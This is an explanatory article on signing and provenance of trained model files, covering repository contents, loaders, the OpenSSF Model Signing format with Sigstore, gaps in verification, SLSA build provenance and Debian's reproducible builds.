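# Signing and Provenance of Trained Model Files Across Software Frameworks

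## What a model file contains and which programs read it

Model signing means attaching a digital signature to the files of a trained machine-learning model. Anyone who downloads the files can then check that they match, byte for byte, what the holder of a particular key released. The practice comes from ordinary software distribution, where publishers have signed programs for decades. Unlike most signed programs, a model file usually does nothing on its own. Another program has to interpret its bytes, build a model from them and do the arithmetic. Several quite different programs can do this with the same file, and the signature on the file does not cover those programs.

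A trained model has two parts. The first is the weights, a very large collection of numbers that training has adjusted until the model does its task well. The weights are grouped into arrays called tensors. A list of numbers is a one-dimensional tensor, a table is a two-dimensional tensor, and tensors can have more dimensions. The second part is the instructions for using the weights, such as which tensors to multiply and in what order. Hugging Face is a company that hosts a public site for sharing models and maintains the Transformers library for loading them. Its guide *Loading models* calls the instructions the architecture and the weights the checkpoint, and notes that people use "model" for either. This can mislead, because a publisher who claims to have signed a model has often signed a checkpoint and a few small files, while the code for the architecture is in someone else's library.

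### The files in a repository

Publishers usually release a language model as a repository, a folder that keeps a history of its changes. A typical one, which Alibaba's Qwen team maintains for its Qwen3-8B model, has 15 files and takes up 16.4 GB.

| File | Size | Contents | What reads it |
|---|---|---|---|
| five `.safetensors` files | 16.4 GB together | the weights | the loader |
| `model.safetensors.index.json` | 32.9 kB | a map from each tensor's name to the file that holds it | the loader |
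| `config.json` | 728 bytes | name and dimensions of the architecture | the loader, before anything else |
| `generation_config.json` | 239 bytes | default settings for choosing the next piece of text | the code that generates text |
| `tokenizer.json`, `vocab.json`, `merges.txt` | about 16 MB together | vocabulary and rules for splitting text | the tokenizer |
| `tokenizer_config.json` | 9.73 kB | tokenizer options, often the chat template too | the tokenizer and a template engine |
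| `README.md`, `LICENSE`, `.gitattributes` | under 30 kB together | documentation, terms, storage settings | people and the version-control system |

Weights take up nearly all of the space. At two bytes per number, 16.4 GB holds about 8.2 billion numbers, consistent with the "8B" in the name. A loader also needs the small files. It uses the index to find each tensor, and it reads the number of layers and the architecture type from `config.json`, which is only 728 bytes.

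A language model works on integers, each of which stands for a token (a word or fragment of a word). The tokenizer translates between text and tokens. A chat model still only continues a sequence of tokens, so the chat template first turns the list of messages into one text, with markers that show where each speaker's turn begins. The template is a small program in Jinja, a language for text files. Jinja's *Template Designer Documentation* explains that variables stand for values to fill in later and tags control the logic.

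The exact markers affect how well a model performs. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* compares two models that different teams tuned from the same Mistral-7B base. One uses bracketed instruction markers around the user's words, and the other uses a marker with the speaker's role before each turn. According to the guide, either model would perform drastically worse with the wrong markers. A template can also contain switches. Hugging Face's *The 4 Things Qwen-3’s Chat Template Teaches Us* describes a larger Qwen3 model whose template inserts an empty block in place of the model's reasoning when the caller turns thinking off.

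The template's location varies. In that larger Qwen3 model it is in `tokenizer_config.json`, and presumably also in Qwen3-8B, which has no separate template file. According to Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*, the library now saves the template to a separate file, `chat_template.jinja`. The location matters for signing. Qwen edited `tokenizer_config.json` in the Qwen3-8B repository about a month after uploading the weights, and a signature on only the five weight files would have remained valid after the edit.

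Some repositories also contain Python code, generally because the architecture is too new for the libraries to support. One example is Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2026. A user's copy on Hugging Face has 118 files totaling 1.56 TB, including 96 weight files and Python files for configuration, prompt formatting and image processing. According to Hugging Face's *Customizing models*, the Transformers library finds such code through the `auto_map` field in `config.json` and runs it only if the user sets the `trust_remote_code` option. Because a repository's owner can change its code at any time, Hugging Face advises users to request a specific revision.

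### Frameworks, loaders and runtimes

A framework, such as the widely used PyTorch, is a software library for building, training and running models. A framework's loader finds the model's files, parses them and reconstructs the model in memory. The runtime then performs the model's computation. A single program often contains both a loader and a runtime, and it may use components from other programs.

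vLLM, a program for serving language models to many users at once, shows how the pieces fit. vLLM's *Integration with Hugging Face* follows the steps for an earlier Qwen model:

1. vLLM fetches `config.json` and uses its `model_type` field to choose how to interpret the rest of the settings.
2. It applies some "historical patches" to the settings in memory, mostly for the method by which the model encodes the position of each token.
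3. It reads the `architectures` field, which for this model contains the name `Qwen2ForCausalLM`, and picks the class of that name from its own registry.
4. It loads a tokenizer through the Transformers library, from the same repository unless the user names a different one.
5. It loads the weights, in the safetensors format where that is available and otherwise in PyTorch's older format.

In step 3, the repository supplies only a name. The code that runs the layers comes from vLLM's developers, whereas loading the same repository in Transformers runs Hugging Face's code for the same architecture. Because of the patches in step 2, even the settings in use can differ from those in the `config.json` on disk. If vLLM has no implementation of an architecture, it automatically uses the Transformers one (vLLM, 2025). A vLLM upgrade that adds native support would therefore change which code runs,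 even if no file in the repository changed.

Other programs do not read this kind of repository. llama.cpp, which many people use to run models on their own computers, reads GGUF files, so someone has to convert the model first. Under the GGUF specification, ggml's *gguf.md*, one file is meant to hold all the information needed to load the model. That includes the chat template, which has its own entry in the file's metadata, according to NobodyWho, the developer of another program for running models locally.

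Contributors to Moonshot AI's page for Kimi K3 pointed out that the model came with no Jinja template. Its prompt format was in a Python file, so programs that do not import the repository's Python, such as llama.cpp, had no prompt format to use. One contributor wrote a template and reported that its output matched the Python code's on 24,000 randomly generated conversations under the Transformers template engine. Another then found that the template failed in llama.cpp's engine when a conversation included the result of a tool call. One variable's name clashed with a built-in function in that engine, and renaming the variable fixed the problem.

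### Hashes and signatures

A cryptographic hash function computes a short, fixed-length value, called a digest, from a file of any length. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 32 bytes whether the input is a 728-byte configuration file or a 4 GB weight file. The same bytes always produce the same digest, and changing a single bit produces an unrelated-looking digest. Nobody knows a practical way to find two different files with the same SHA-256 digest, so the digest can identify a file's exact contents.

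Two model files can hold the same weights and still have different digests, because a digest depends on a file's exact bytes rather than their meaning. A safetensors file opens with a header that describes its contents, and Docs.rs' *Crate safetensors* notes that blank spaces may follow the header as padding. Adding eight spaces and correcting the recorded header length changes the digest completely but leaves every weight the same.

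Software computes a digital signature from a digest and a private key, which the signer keeps secret. The signer publishes a matching public key, which anyone can use to check that the signature belongs to that digest. A successful check shows that somebody with the private key signed those bytes. The check also succeeds if the key was stolen or if the signer never examined the file's contents.

### From signed bytes to output

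The path from file to answer takes two steps, and it helps to write them down. A parser P (the part of the loader that interprets the bytes) takes the bytes b and some settings s and produces a model M:

M = P(b, s)

A runtime R then works in an execution environment e, which means the software versions, compiler, settings and hardware. It takes the model and an input x and produces an output y:

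y = R(M, x, e)

A signature on the file fixes only b. The signer decides what b includes. If the signature covers only the weight files, `config.json` is part of s, and anyone who can edit it can change M without invalidating the signature. If the signature covers the whole folder, `config.json` is part of b. Options the user passes when starting the program are part of s in both cases.

Those options can change how a program uses the weights, or whether it uses them at all. In Hugging Face's loading guide, one Llama 2 checkpoint loads as a text generator, a classifier or a question-answering model, depending on the class the caller names. The caller can also override the number type in `config.json`, and the loader then converts the weights as it reads them. vLLM has a "dummy" load format that skips downloading the weights. With that format, a signature on the weight files would still be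 valid but would have no bearing on what the program computes.

For a language model, the input x consists of tokens, which the chat template and the tokenizer produce before R begins. Two people can therefore type the same question into two programs and give the same M different inputs.

Someone about to run a downloaded model may want to know who vouched for its bytes b, how the publisher made them, and what the machine will compute from them. These are separate questions. A signature is evidence of who vouched for b. Provenance covers how the publisher made b, including the data and code used. A valid signature doesn't establish this, because the same key can sign a carefully trained model or a sabotaged one. What the machine will compute depends on P, s, R, x and e as well as b, and someone could know all of these without knowing who released the file.

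### Four bytes with several meanings

A very small file is enough to show why b does not determine M. Take these four bytes, in the hexadecimal notation that programmers use:

00 00 80 3F

Most current computers are little-endian, meaning they store the least significant byte of a number first. The bytes form the hexadecimal number 3F800000 when read this way as a single unit. Its value depends on the number type the parser uses.

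| Assumed type | Value |
|---|---|
| one 32-bit float | 1.0 |
| one 32-bit integer | 1065353216 |
| two bfloat16 numbers | 0.0 and 1.0 |
| two 16-bit floats | 0.0 and 1.875 |

The last two rows differ because the formats divide 16 bits differently. Both start with one bit for the sign. Bfloat16, which is the upper half of a 32-bit float, uses the next eight bits for the exponent, which sets the scale, and seven for the fraction. The ordinary 16-bit float uses five bits for the exponent and ten for the fraction. In both formats the first two bytes, 00 00, represent zero. The other two form 3F80. In bfloat16 this gives an exponent of 0 and a fraction of all zero bits, so the value is 1.0. In the 16-bit float the exponent is also 0, but three of the bits used for the exponent in bfloat16 are part of the fraction and add 0.875, so the value is 1.875.

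All four readings start from the same bytes, so the file has one digest and one valid signature. Formats deal with the ambiguity by recording the type. A safetensors header lists the number type, shape and position of every tensor, so any program that follows the header reads the numbers as the intended type. Byte order can still be ambiguous. The GGUF specification allows big-endian files, in which the most significant byte comes first, but provides no way for a program to tell which order a file uses. ggml's guidance is to assume little-endian order if there is no other information. In big-endian order, the four bytes above become the integer 32831 or, as a 32-bit float, a number small enough to treat as zero for most purposes.

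### The order of additions

Suppose now that every program agrees on M. The output can still differ, because computers round after each operation and the result then depends on the order of the operations. In ordinary arithmetic, 100000000 − 100000000 + 1 equals 1 however one groups the terms. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic it does not:

(100000000 − 100000000) + 1 = 1

100000000 + (−100000000 + 1) = 0

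A 32-bit float holds 24 significant binary digits, so between 2²⁶ and 2²⁷ it can hold only multiples of 8. The number 100000000 is in this range and is a multiple of 8, so the format can hold it exactly. In the second line, the computer first works out −100000000 + 1. The format cannot hold the true answer, −99999999, so the computer rounds it to the nearest value it can hold, −100000000, which loses the 1. Adding 100000000 then gives 0. In the first line, the large numbers cancel before the 1 is added, so nothing is lost. Every addition in both lines follows the rounding rule.

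A language model's computation consists largely of long sums. The vectors that pass between layers in Kimi K3 have 7,168 entries, and multiplying one by a full weight matrix means adding 7,168 products for each number in the result. Graphics processors split each sum among many small units and combine the partial totals. The grouping depends on the program, its settings and the chip. All of that belongs to R and e. The terms in a real model are usually much closer in size than 100000000 and 1, so most discrepancies are in the last digits.

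## How a model is signed and how the signature is checked

*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends signing a single list of all the files in a model's repository, in a format called OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS). If a publisher instead signed each of the 15 files in a repository like Qwen3-8B's separately, users would have to fetch and check 15 signatures. Someone could also combine the weights from one release with the settings from another, and every signature would still be valid.

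In April 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) released a Python library and command-line tool for signing models. In June it published OMS, which *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) presents as a standard version of the library's signature format that other programs can implement. Mihai Maruseac, who leads OpenSSF's working group on AI, later said on its podcast *What's in the SOSS?* (2026) that the standard was needed because all the tools were in Python and some developers wanted to write their own in Go, C++ or Rust.

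### From a folder to a signature

The tool signs a folder in five steps:

1. It computes a digest of every file. SHA-256 is the default, and Sigstore's *model_signing.hashing*, the documentation for this part of the library, also lists BLAKE2 and BLAKE3. For very large files, the signer can have the tool hash pieces of 1 GB in parallel.
2. It writes the manifest, which pairs the path of each file with its digest.
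3. It puts the manifest into an in-toto statement. In-toto is a standard layout for claims about software. A statement has a subject (the thing the claim is about), a type of claim, and the claim itself, which in-toto calls the predicate.
4. It wraps the statement in an envelope, using a format called the Dead Simple Signing Envelope, and signs it.
5. It saves the envelope as a Sigstore bundle, a JSON file that also holds the material for checking the signature, such as a certificate.

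The bundle is a separate file, often `model.sig`, so the publisher doesn't have to change the model's own files. Putting the signature inside the model would require adapting every model format, which CoSAI considered impractical. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) describes the manifest as the innermost layer of the bundle.

For a model with three files, the statement looks roughly like this (the digests are invented and shortened):

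```
{
  "subject": [{"name": "small-model", "digest": {"sha256": "51c0…e2"}}],
  "predicateType": "model_signing/signature/v1.0",
  "predicate": {
    "serialization": {"method": "files", "hash_type": "sha256"},
    "resources": [
      {"name": "config.json",       "digest": "a41f…07"},
      {"name": "model.safetensors", "digest": "c9d2…5b"},
      {"name": "tokenizer.json",    "digest": "3e88…f1"}
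    ]
  }
}
```

The digest in the first line represents the whole model. ralphbean calls it the root hash in *Model Transfer and Attestation Lifecycle*, a post on the project's issue tracker. The library code that hsiangjenli quotes in *Introduction to sigstore's model signing tool* has the same parts. The project's own introduction, Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), instead describes the subject as the list of files, which may be left over from a format the developers tried before version 1.0. The signature covers every path and digest in both layouts.

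To verify a model, the tool first checks the signature on the envelope. It then hashes the files on disk and compares the results with the digests in the signed manifest. If someone changes one byte of `config.json`, the file's digest no longer matches the manifest, and changing the manifest to match would break the signature. The tool does this without parsing the files.

### Files that the signature leaves out

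By default, the tool ignores the version-control files `.git`, `.gitattributes`, `.gitignore` and `.github`. A signature for the Qwen3-8B repository would therefore cover 14 of its 15 files. The signer can also ignore other paths, such as `README.md` in the documentation's example.

Sigstore describes ignored files as ones that don't affect the model's behavior or that the publisher won't distribute, but the tool cannot check this. A publisher who ignored `config.json` would still get a valid signature, but it would not cover the settings in that file. Users have to look at the manifest to know what a signature covers.

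A symbolic link is a folder entry that points to a file somewhere else, possibly outside the folder. By default, the tool stops with an error if it finds one. If the user allows links, the tool hashes the files they point to, so the result depends on files that other programs may be able to change.

The check also fails if someone adds a file after the publisher has signed, because the manifest that the tool computes from the folder then has an extra entry. IBM's instructions for checking its Granite models, *Signature verification*, warn users to make sure that they haven't added, removed or modified any files. The check can be inconvenient when a program leaves a harmless file in the folder. Sigstore's *Releases* lists an option, `--ignore_unsigned_files`, that makes the tool skip files that aren't in the signed manifest, but this also lets through a file that an attacker added, such as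 a new chat template, which a loader might then read. CoSAI suggests that hubs could reject uploads containing files that aren't in the signed manifest.

### Keys, certificates and logins

OMS supports several signing methods that all produce the same kind of bundle. The simplest uses a key pair with no record of who owns it. With a certificate, an authority such as a company's security department vouches that a public key belongs to a particular holder, and users need only the authority's root certificate to check the signature. Since version 1.1, publishers can also keep the private key on a hardware device, such as a USB security key.

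The third way, which OpenSSF recommends, is keyless signing through Sigstore, an open-source project that provides public signing services. The signer logs in through an identity provider, such as Google, GitHub or Microsoft, which issues a token identifying the signer. The signing tool creates a new key pair, and Sigstore's certificate authority issues a certificate that ties the public key to the signer's identity. According to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the certificate lasts only long enough to sign one model. The tool signs the model, records the signature and certificate in a public transparency log, and then puts proof of the log entry in the bundle.

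"Keyless" means the signer has no long-lived key to look after. Users can still check the signature years later, because the log entry shows that the signer made it while the certificate was valid.

An automated job can also log in. For a job on GitHub Actions, GitHub's service for running scripts, the identity consists of the repository, the script's path and the branch. A user can then require that a particular script signed the model, although anyone who can change the script on that branch could also get a signature.

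| Method | What the signer has to protect | What the user needs | If an attacker gets hold of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare key | a private key | the public key | the attacker can sign until users stop accepting the key |
| Certificate | a private key | the authority's root certificate | the authority can revoke the certificate, which helps users who check for revocations |
| Keyless | a login account or automated job | the signer's identity and identity provider | the attacker can sign while in control of it, but leaves entries in the log |

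Maruseac described keys and certificates as a stopgap for organizations that haven't adopted Sigstore. They also suit computers with no internet connection, which can't reach Sigstore's public services.

### Naming the expected signer

The user must give the verification tool the model folder, the signature file and a description of the expected signer. For keyless signing, the description consists of an identity and an identity provider. Sigstore's *model_signing* explains that signing works with default settings but verification does not, because no default would make sense. The right setting depends on whom the user trusts.

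The most important part of the check is confirming that the signer is the one expected. Suppose an attacker downloads Qwen3-8B, changes one of the weight files, and signs the result through Sigstore with a new Google account. The files match the manifest, Sigstore issued the certificate, and the log has an entry for the signature. A program that looked only for a valid signature would accept the model, but one that expected Qwen's identity would reject it.

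Impostors are a problem on model hubs. Maruseac said that several accounts on Hugging Face offer Llama models, which come from Meta. Some of the accounts belong to security researchers who uploaded malicious models to show that a name does not prove a model's origin. Any of these accounts could validly sign its uploads, so CoSAI advises users to decide whether they trust an identity before they check its signature.

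In IBM's instructions for Granite, the user runs a command that specifies the expected identity, `Granite.Preview@ibm.com`, and the provider, IBM's own login service. The text above the command gives the same address in lower case, which could matter if the verifier's comparison is case-sensitive. Users also need a trustworthy source for the identity, which IBM publishes on its own website. If a publisher gave it only on the model's hub page, someone who took over the hub could change the model, the signature and the expected identity together.

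The certificate method is less strict about who signed the model. In Maruseac and colleagues' command for it, the user supplies a root certificate but no signer's name. The command therefore appears to accept a signature from anyone whose certificate was issued under that root, which could be many people in a large company.

### Who signs and who verifies

More organizations sign models than check signatures automatically. NVIDIA has signed all of its own models published in its NGC catalog since March 2025, according to CoSAI. IBM signs Granite models but calls the feature experimental and warns that it may change in incompatible ways.

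OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype from Kaggle, Google's site for sharing datasets and models. The prototype signs models during upload, using the uploader's Kaggle identity, then checks the signature and displays the result. In July 2026, Maruseac described Kaggle's upload library and servers as already doing this. Neither account gives the number of signed models, so it is hard to tell how widely the feature is used beyond the prototype.

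When version 1.0 of the library came out, Sigstore named Hugging Face as a hub that could integrate it. In the 2026 podcast, Maruseac gave only NVIDIA and Kaggle as examples of hubs that had adopted signing. But a publisher can provide a signature without the hub's help, because it is an ordinary file that can go in the repository with the other files.

| Place | Who signs | Who verifies |
|---|---|---|
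| NVIDIA NGC | NVIDIA, for its own models | users, if they run the tool |
| Kaggle | the upload library, in the uploader's name | Kaggle, and users if they run the tool |
| IBM Granite | IBM | users, if they run the tool |
| Kubernetes clusters with Sigstore's add-on | the model's publisher or the cluster's owner | the cluster, before the program starts |

The add-on in the last row is for Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many machines. Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* explains how it works. An administrator writes down the expected identity and provider, and the add-on checks the model before the program that uses it can start. If the check fails, the program doesn't run. The add-on was an early version when Sigstore announced it, and it checks only programs that someone has labeled, so unlabeled programs start without a check.

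Frameworks don't yet verify models for every user. Maruseac hoped that PyTorch and similar frameworks would one day verify a model before loading it, which would protect users who never run the tool themselves. He also suggested adding verification to programs such as Ollama, which download models in the background.

### Checking during the download

Large models take a long time to hash, so the delay a signature check adds depends on when it happens. In *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, Kliukovkin (2026) measured this delay for KServe, a platform for serving models on Kubernetes.

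Kubernetes runs programs from packages called container images. A cluster can identify an image by its digest and check its signature before starting it. The model usually isn't in the image. A helper program downloads it from a storage service or hub when the server starts. The cluster has finished its checks by then, so they don't cover the model.

One solution is to package the model as a container image too. Kliukovkin added this option to KServe. It also made restarts much faster, because each machine keeps a copy of the image. With a 140 GB package, about the size of a model with 70 billion parameters, a server that already had a copy was ready in 11.7 seconds. Downloading the files from storage again took 40.7 minutes. The first start was slower with the image, at about 76 minutes compared with 39, because the software wrote the data to disk and then unpacked it.

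For models that remain ordinary files, Kliukovkin proposed a check inside the helper program. An administrator could specify an exact digest, an expected signer, or both. In strict mode, the server would not start if the check failed for any reason. A missing signature would count as a failure, because an attacker who controls the storage can delete the signature. A milder mode would report the problem but start the server anyway. Kliukovkin regards this mode as a way to introduce the check gradually, and it gives no protection against an attacker. KServe's developers were still reviewing the proposal when he wrote.

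He then measured how much time hashing would add, using SHA-256 and files of mostly random data:

| | 14 GB | 140 GB |
|---|---|---|
| Download only | 190.3 s | 2,220.4 s |
| Download, hashing the data as it arrives | 190.4 s | 2,219.8 s |
| Download, then hash the files | 203.6 s | 3,406.8 s |

Hashing the data as it arrived added almost no time, because the processor could hash faster than the data came in. Hashing after the download added 7% for the 14 GB model and 53% for the 140 GB model. The test machine had 32 GB of memory, so it could keep the smaller model in memory after the download but had to read the larger one from disk again.

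The 53% figure depends heavily on the disk, which was limited to 125 MiB per second. At that speed, reading 140 GB takes about 1,070 seconds, close to the 1,186 seconds that the separate check added. A faster disk would reduce the delay. The OMS command-line tool works on a folder that is already on disk, so anyone who runs it after downloading a large model should expect the slower, separate check.

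Kliukovkin measured only hashing, not the time to check the signature itself, which he expected not to depend on the model's size. He was testing his own proposal, but he published his data and test programs so that others could repeat the work.

### Between the check and the load

Another program could change the files after they pass the check but before a loader opens them. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use gap. In Kliukovkin's design, the helper program checks the files once and leaves them in storage that other containers in the same group can reach, so a malicious container could alter them afterward. If the model server crashes and restarts by itself, it reads the files again without a new check.

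Giving the server read-only access to the files helps, but doesn't stop another container with write access from changing them. CoSAI advises checking the signature immediately before the loader reads the files, which shortens the time between the check and the load. To remove that gap, the loader would have to hash the same copy of the bytes that it parses.

The signature check shows that the files on disk matched the manifest at the time of the check. The application opens those files later, so Google (2025) overstated what the check proves when it said, in announcing the signing library, that users can verify that an application uses exactly the model its developers created.

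*Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) moves the check to after loading. It hashes the weights in the memory of the graphics processor (GPU) that will run the model. SHA-256 normally processes data in order, with each step depending on the one before, which suits a GPU badly. Sentry instead divides the weights into blocks of 8,192 bytes and hashes many blocks at once. It then combines the digests in pairs until one remains, forming a Merkle tree.

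A loaded model's tensors are scattered across GPU memory. Copying them into one block before hashing would need as much extra memory as the model itself, about 8.6 GB for GPT2-XL, the largest model tested. The better version of Sentry hashes the tensors in place and needs only 54 MB extra. It was between 11 and 269 times as fast as ordinary hashing on a CPU, depending on the model and hash function. Signing the resulting digest took about 9 milliseconds.

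The speedup was largest with SHA3 and smaller with SHA-256, because modern CPUs have special instructions for SHA-256. The CPU baseline used Python's standard hashing library. The OMS library can hash pieces of a file in parallel, so a well-configured CPU check might be faster than the baseline. GPT2-XL has 1.6 billion parameters, about a fifth as many as Qwen3-8B. Sentry works only on NVIDIA GPUs.

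Sentry checks the weights in the loaded model M, after parsing, whereas an OMS signature covers the file bytes b. Sentry would therefore detect a change to the weight files between an earlier check and loading. The publisher has to sign Sentry's digest separately because it doesn't match the digest of any file. If a loader converts the weights to another number type, as Transformers can, the digest would presumably change and the check would fail.

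The digest also leaves out much of M. Gan and Ghodsi's algorithms hash only the contents of the tensors, not their names, shapes or number types. The bytes 00 00 80 3F would have the same digest whether the program treated them as one 32-bit number or two 16-bit numbers. The check doesn't cover the tokenizer, the chat template or the code that runs the layers either.

### What an attacker can still do

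A signature protects well against anyone who can change files between the publisher and the user, such as someone who breaks into a hub, runs an altered mirror or interferes with a download. The attacker can replace the model but can't produce a signature from the expected signer. Anyone can copy signed files to another site, and users can check the copy without trusting the site.

A signature protects a model only against changes made after signing. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) notes that nothing on model hubs showed whether an uploaded model matched the one that came out of training. If the publisher signs at upload, an employee could alter the weights beforehand, and the signature would cover the altered version. CoSAI recommends signing as soon as training ends and again at publication.

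Kaggle's method signs a model with the uploader's identity on the hub, and the hub itself confirms that identity. Someone who took full control of the hub's login system could probably obtain certificates in other users' names. The false signatures would appear in Sigstore's log, but they would still pass when users checked them. Signing with a login from outside the hub avoids this problem.

Even when the user checks the signer, a malicious distributor can supply an older model, although CoSAI claims that signing "completely" eliminates the risk of such a distributor altering a model. Suppose a publisher releases a model, finds a serious fault and releases a corrected version. An attacker who controls the hub could offer the faulty version under the new name, with its original signature. The check would pass because the files match the signature and the signer is correct. Kliukovkin points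 out that the attacker could also substitute a different model from the same publisher. He proposes checking the signer, the model's name and, where possible, its version. Specifying an exact digest also prevents the substitution, but someone has to update the digest for every new release.

Attackers can also remove signatures. This works against any user who accepts unsigned models, and people who use models from many publishers still almost have to accept them. A similar problem has come up in planning version 2 of OMS, which would put many signed statements about a model in one file. The developers first proposed one statement per line, but Maruseac noted that somebody could then delete a line.

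Checking a signature doesn't protect users if the signer is dishonest or careless. CoSAI acknowledges that a signature doesn't guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness. But a signature makes it harder for the publisher to deny having released the files, and users can stop trusting that publisher afterwards.

If an attacker steals a bare private key, the publisher may never find out. With keyless signing, each signature made through a stolen account appears in the log, and Sigstore advises publishers to watch for entries under their own identity. A publisher who does so can warn users soon after the theft, but the check would have passed for anyone who downloaded the model before the warning.

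## Build provenance, reproducible builds and the difficulty of repeating training

A signature on the weights doesn't cover how the publisher made them, so the publisher can also sign a provenance record that describes the data, code and process used. Hashing the file can't confirm that this description is true. A user has to trust whoever wrote the record, repeat the process, or find other evidence that the record is accurate.

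### A build record, field by field

Provenance usually takes the form of an attestation, a signed statement about an artifact. The in-toto format that OMS uses to list files can also hold provenance in its predicate field.

Under in-toto's *Statement layer specification*, a verifier matches an attestation to a file by digest alone. Names are optional, so a renamed model keeps its attestation, and another file can't acquire it by taking the model's name. An attestation may list a file's digests from several hash functions, and a single match is enough. If a verifier accepts an old, weak hash function, it will also accept a file that an attacker has crafted to have the same weak digest, even though the SHA-256 digests differ.

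The model signature and the build provenance also need digests of the same thing. An OMS signature may identify a whole folder by its root hash, whereas a build platform might list each output file separately. A verifier would then have to look up the individual files in the OMS manifest to connect the two.

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an industry specification, defines a predicate for build provenance. Suppose a small lab rents a cloud service to fine-tune a model, which means training an existing model further on new data. The service could issue the record below. The names and digests are invented, and plain names replace the web addresses that real records use as identifiers.

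```
{
  "_type": "in-toto statement v1",
  "subject": [
    {"name": "model.safetensors", "digest": {"sha256": "c9d2…5b"}}
  ],
  "predicateType": "SLSA provenance v1",
  "predicate": {
    "buildDefinition": {
      "buildType": "fine-tuning job v1",
      "externalParameters": {
        "repository": "small-lab/train",
        "ref": "main",
        "baseModel": "base-8b",
        "dataset": "support-chats",
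        "epochs": "3"
      },
      "internalParameters": {"machine": "8-gpu-node"},
      "resolvedDependencies": [
        {"name": "train",         "digest": {"gitCommit": "7e10…c4"}},
        {"name": "base-8b",       "digest": {"sha256": "88ab…30"}},
        {"name": "support-chats", "digest": {"sha256": "f2c6…19"}}
      ]
    },
    "runDetails": {
      "builder": {"id": "example-cloud/hosted-trainer"},
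      "metadata": {"invocationId": "run-4182"}
    }
  }
}
```

| Field | Contents here | What a verifier does with it |
|---|---|---|
| `subject` | digest of the weight file | compares it with the downloaded file |
| `buildType` | the kind of job | uses it to interpret the parameters |
| `externalParameters` | what the lab asked for: code, base model, data, three passes over the data | compares every value with what it expected, and rejects unfamiliar ones |
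| `internalParameters` | what the service chose: the type of machine | can skip it, having already decided to trust the service |
| `resolvedDependencies` | exact versions of the code, base model and data | can look for provenance on each of them in turn |
| `builder.id` | the service that ran the job | decides whether to trust it |
| `metadata` | the job's number | uses it to find logs |

The parameters and dependencies overlap on purpose. The lab asked for the branch `main`, which changes whenever someone edits the code, so the commit digest under `resolvedDependencies` identifies the version that the service fetched.

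The rest of the record is only as trustworthy as the builder named in `builder.id`. SLSA defines the builder to include all the software, hardware and people that a verifier must trust to run the job and write the record faithfully. A verifier must also check that the signer is authorized to sign for that builder. In SLSA's example, GitHub can sign for builds on GitHub Actions but not for builds on Google's cloud.

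At its highest level, SLSA requires a complete list of external parameters but only a "best effort" at listing dependencies. If the lab's training script downloaded another 10,000 conversations while it ran, the service might not detect the download, and the record could omit it and still satisfy the specification. This gap is more serious for models than for most software because the training data largely determines what a model learns.

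### What each SLSA level lets a verifier conclude

The current version of SLSA, 1.2, has a Build track with levels from 0 to 3, which SLSA's *Build* describes:

| Level | Requirement | What a verifier can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Build L0 | none | nothing |
| Build L1 | a record of how the publisher built the artifact, possibly incomplete or unsigned | the record can reveal honest mistakes, but anyone could have forged it |
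| Build L2 | a hosted build platform generates and signs the record | nobody changed the artifact after the build, unless they attacked the platform or the build itself |
| Build L3 | the platform also isolates builds from one another and keeps its signing key away from the build steps | the artifact very probably came from the stated source and process, even if an insider or another customer tried to interfere |

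At L1, a verifier could notice that a publisher had accidentally built from code that was never in the official repository. At L2, a verifier would also catch an employee who replaced the weights after training, because the new file's digest wouldn't match the platform's record. A malicious training script might still be able to reach the platform's signing key and write a false record at L2, but L3 prevents this.

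An early draft of SLSA also had a level 4, which *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (McCann, 2026) still describes as the top level. SLSA's *Future directions* lists that level's requirements, including reproducible builds and a complete list of dependencies, as candidates for a possible Build L4. SLSA 1.2 instead added a separate track for source code, whose second level concerns history and provenance.

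None of the levels specifies whether the builder and the publisher must be different organizations. They are different in the fine-tuning example, so the lab would need the cloud service's help to falsify the record. But a large developer that trains on its own cluster could run an L3 platform and sign its own provenance. That record would protect users against a single dishonest employee or a stolen upload password, but it would add little to an ordinary signature if the company as a whole wanted to deceive them.

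### Rebuilding software to check it

Reproducible builds reduce the need to trust any one builder. *Reproducing Debian in the real world* (Levsen, 2026) gives the Reproducible Builds project's definition, under which a build is reproducible if any party can recreate bit-for-bit identical copies of the specified artifacts from the same source code, build environment and instructions. Users can then compare the publisher's file with copies that other people built.

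Developers must first remove accidental variation between builds. If a compiler writes the current time into each program, two builds started a second apart will have unrelated digests even though the programs do the same thing. Developers can fix this by using the date of the last source change instead. Timestamps are the most common cause of differences on Levsen's list, followed by build paths (the names of the folders used for the build).

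Other variation is legitimate, because a different compiler version may produce different instructions. The publisher therefore has to record the build environment so others can recreate it. Debian, a free operating system made up of tens of thousands of packages, does this with `.buildinfo` files, which its developers designed in 2014. When a Debian server builds a package, it also writes one of these files, listing the versions of the software installed for the build. The rebuilding service that Levsen describes, reproduce.debian.net, uses that list to set up a matching environment, rebuilds the package, and compares the result with the file that Debian distributes.

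On May 9, 2026, the service could reproduce 97.2% of the packages for amd64 (Debian's name for 64-bit Intel and AMD processors) in forky, the Debian release then in development. The rate was 98.3% for packages that work on any type of processor. The amd64 rate for trixie, the previous release, was 95.6%.

Reproducible Builds also runs a separate test that builds packages under deliberately varied conditions to find what makes their output differ. In June 2026, 95.4% of forky's packages for amd64 passed, 3.3% produced different output, and most of the rest failed to build. A package can fail this test and still be reproducible in the environment that Debian recorded, so the 97.2% figure better indicates whether users can check what they install.

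Debian announced in *bits from the release team* (2026) that its software now keeps new packages out of the next release if nobody can reproduce them, and blocks updates that make a reproducible package unreproducible. In a follow-up message, *Re*, Gevers (2026) invited maintainers to request exceptions. Levsen said that packages that were already unreproducible can stay for now.

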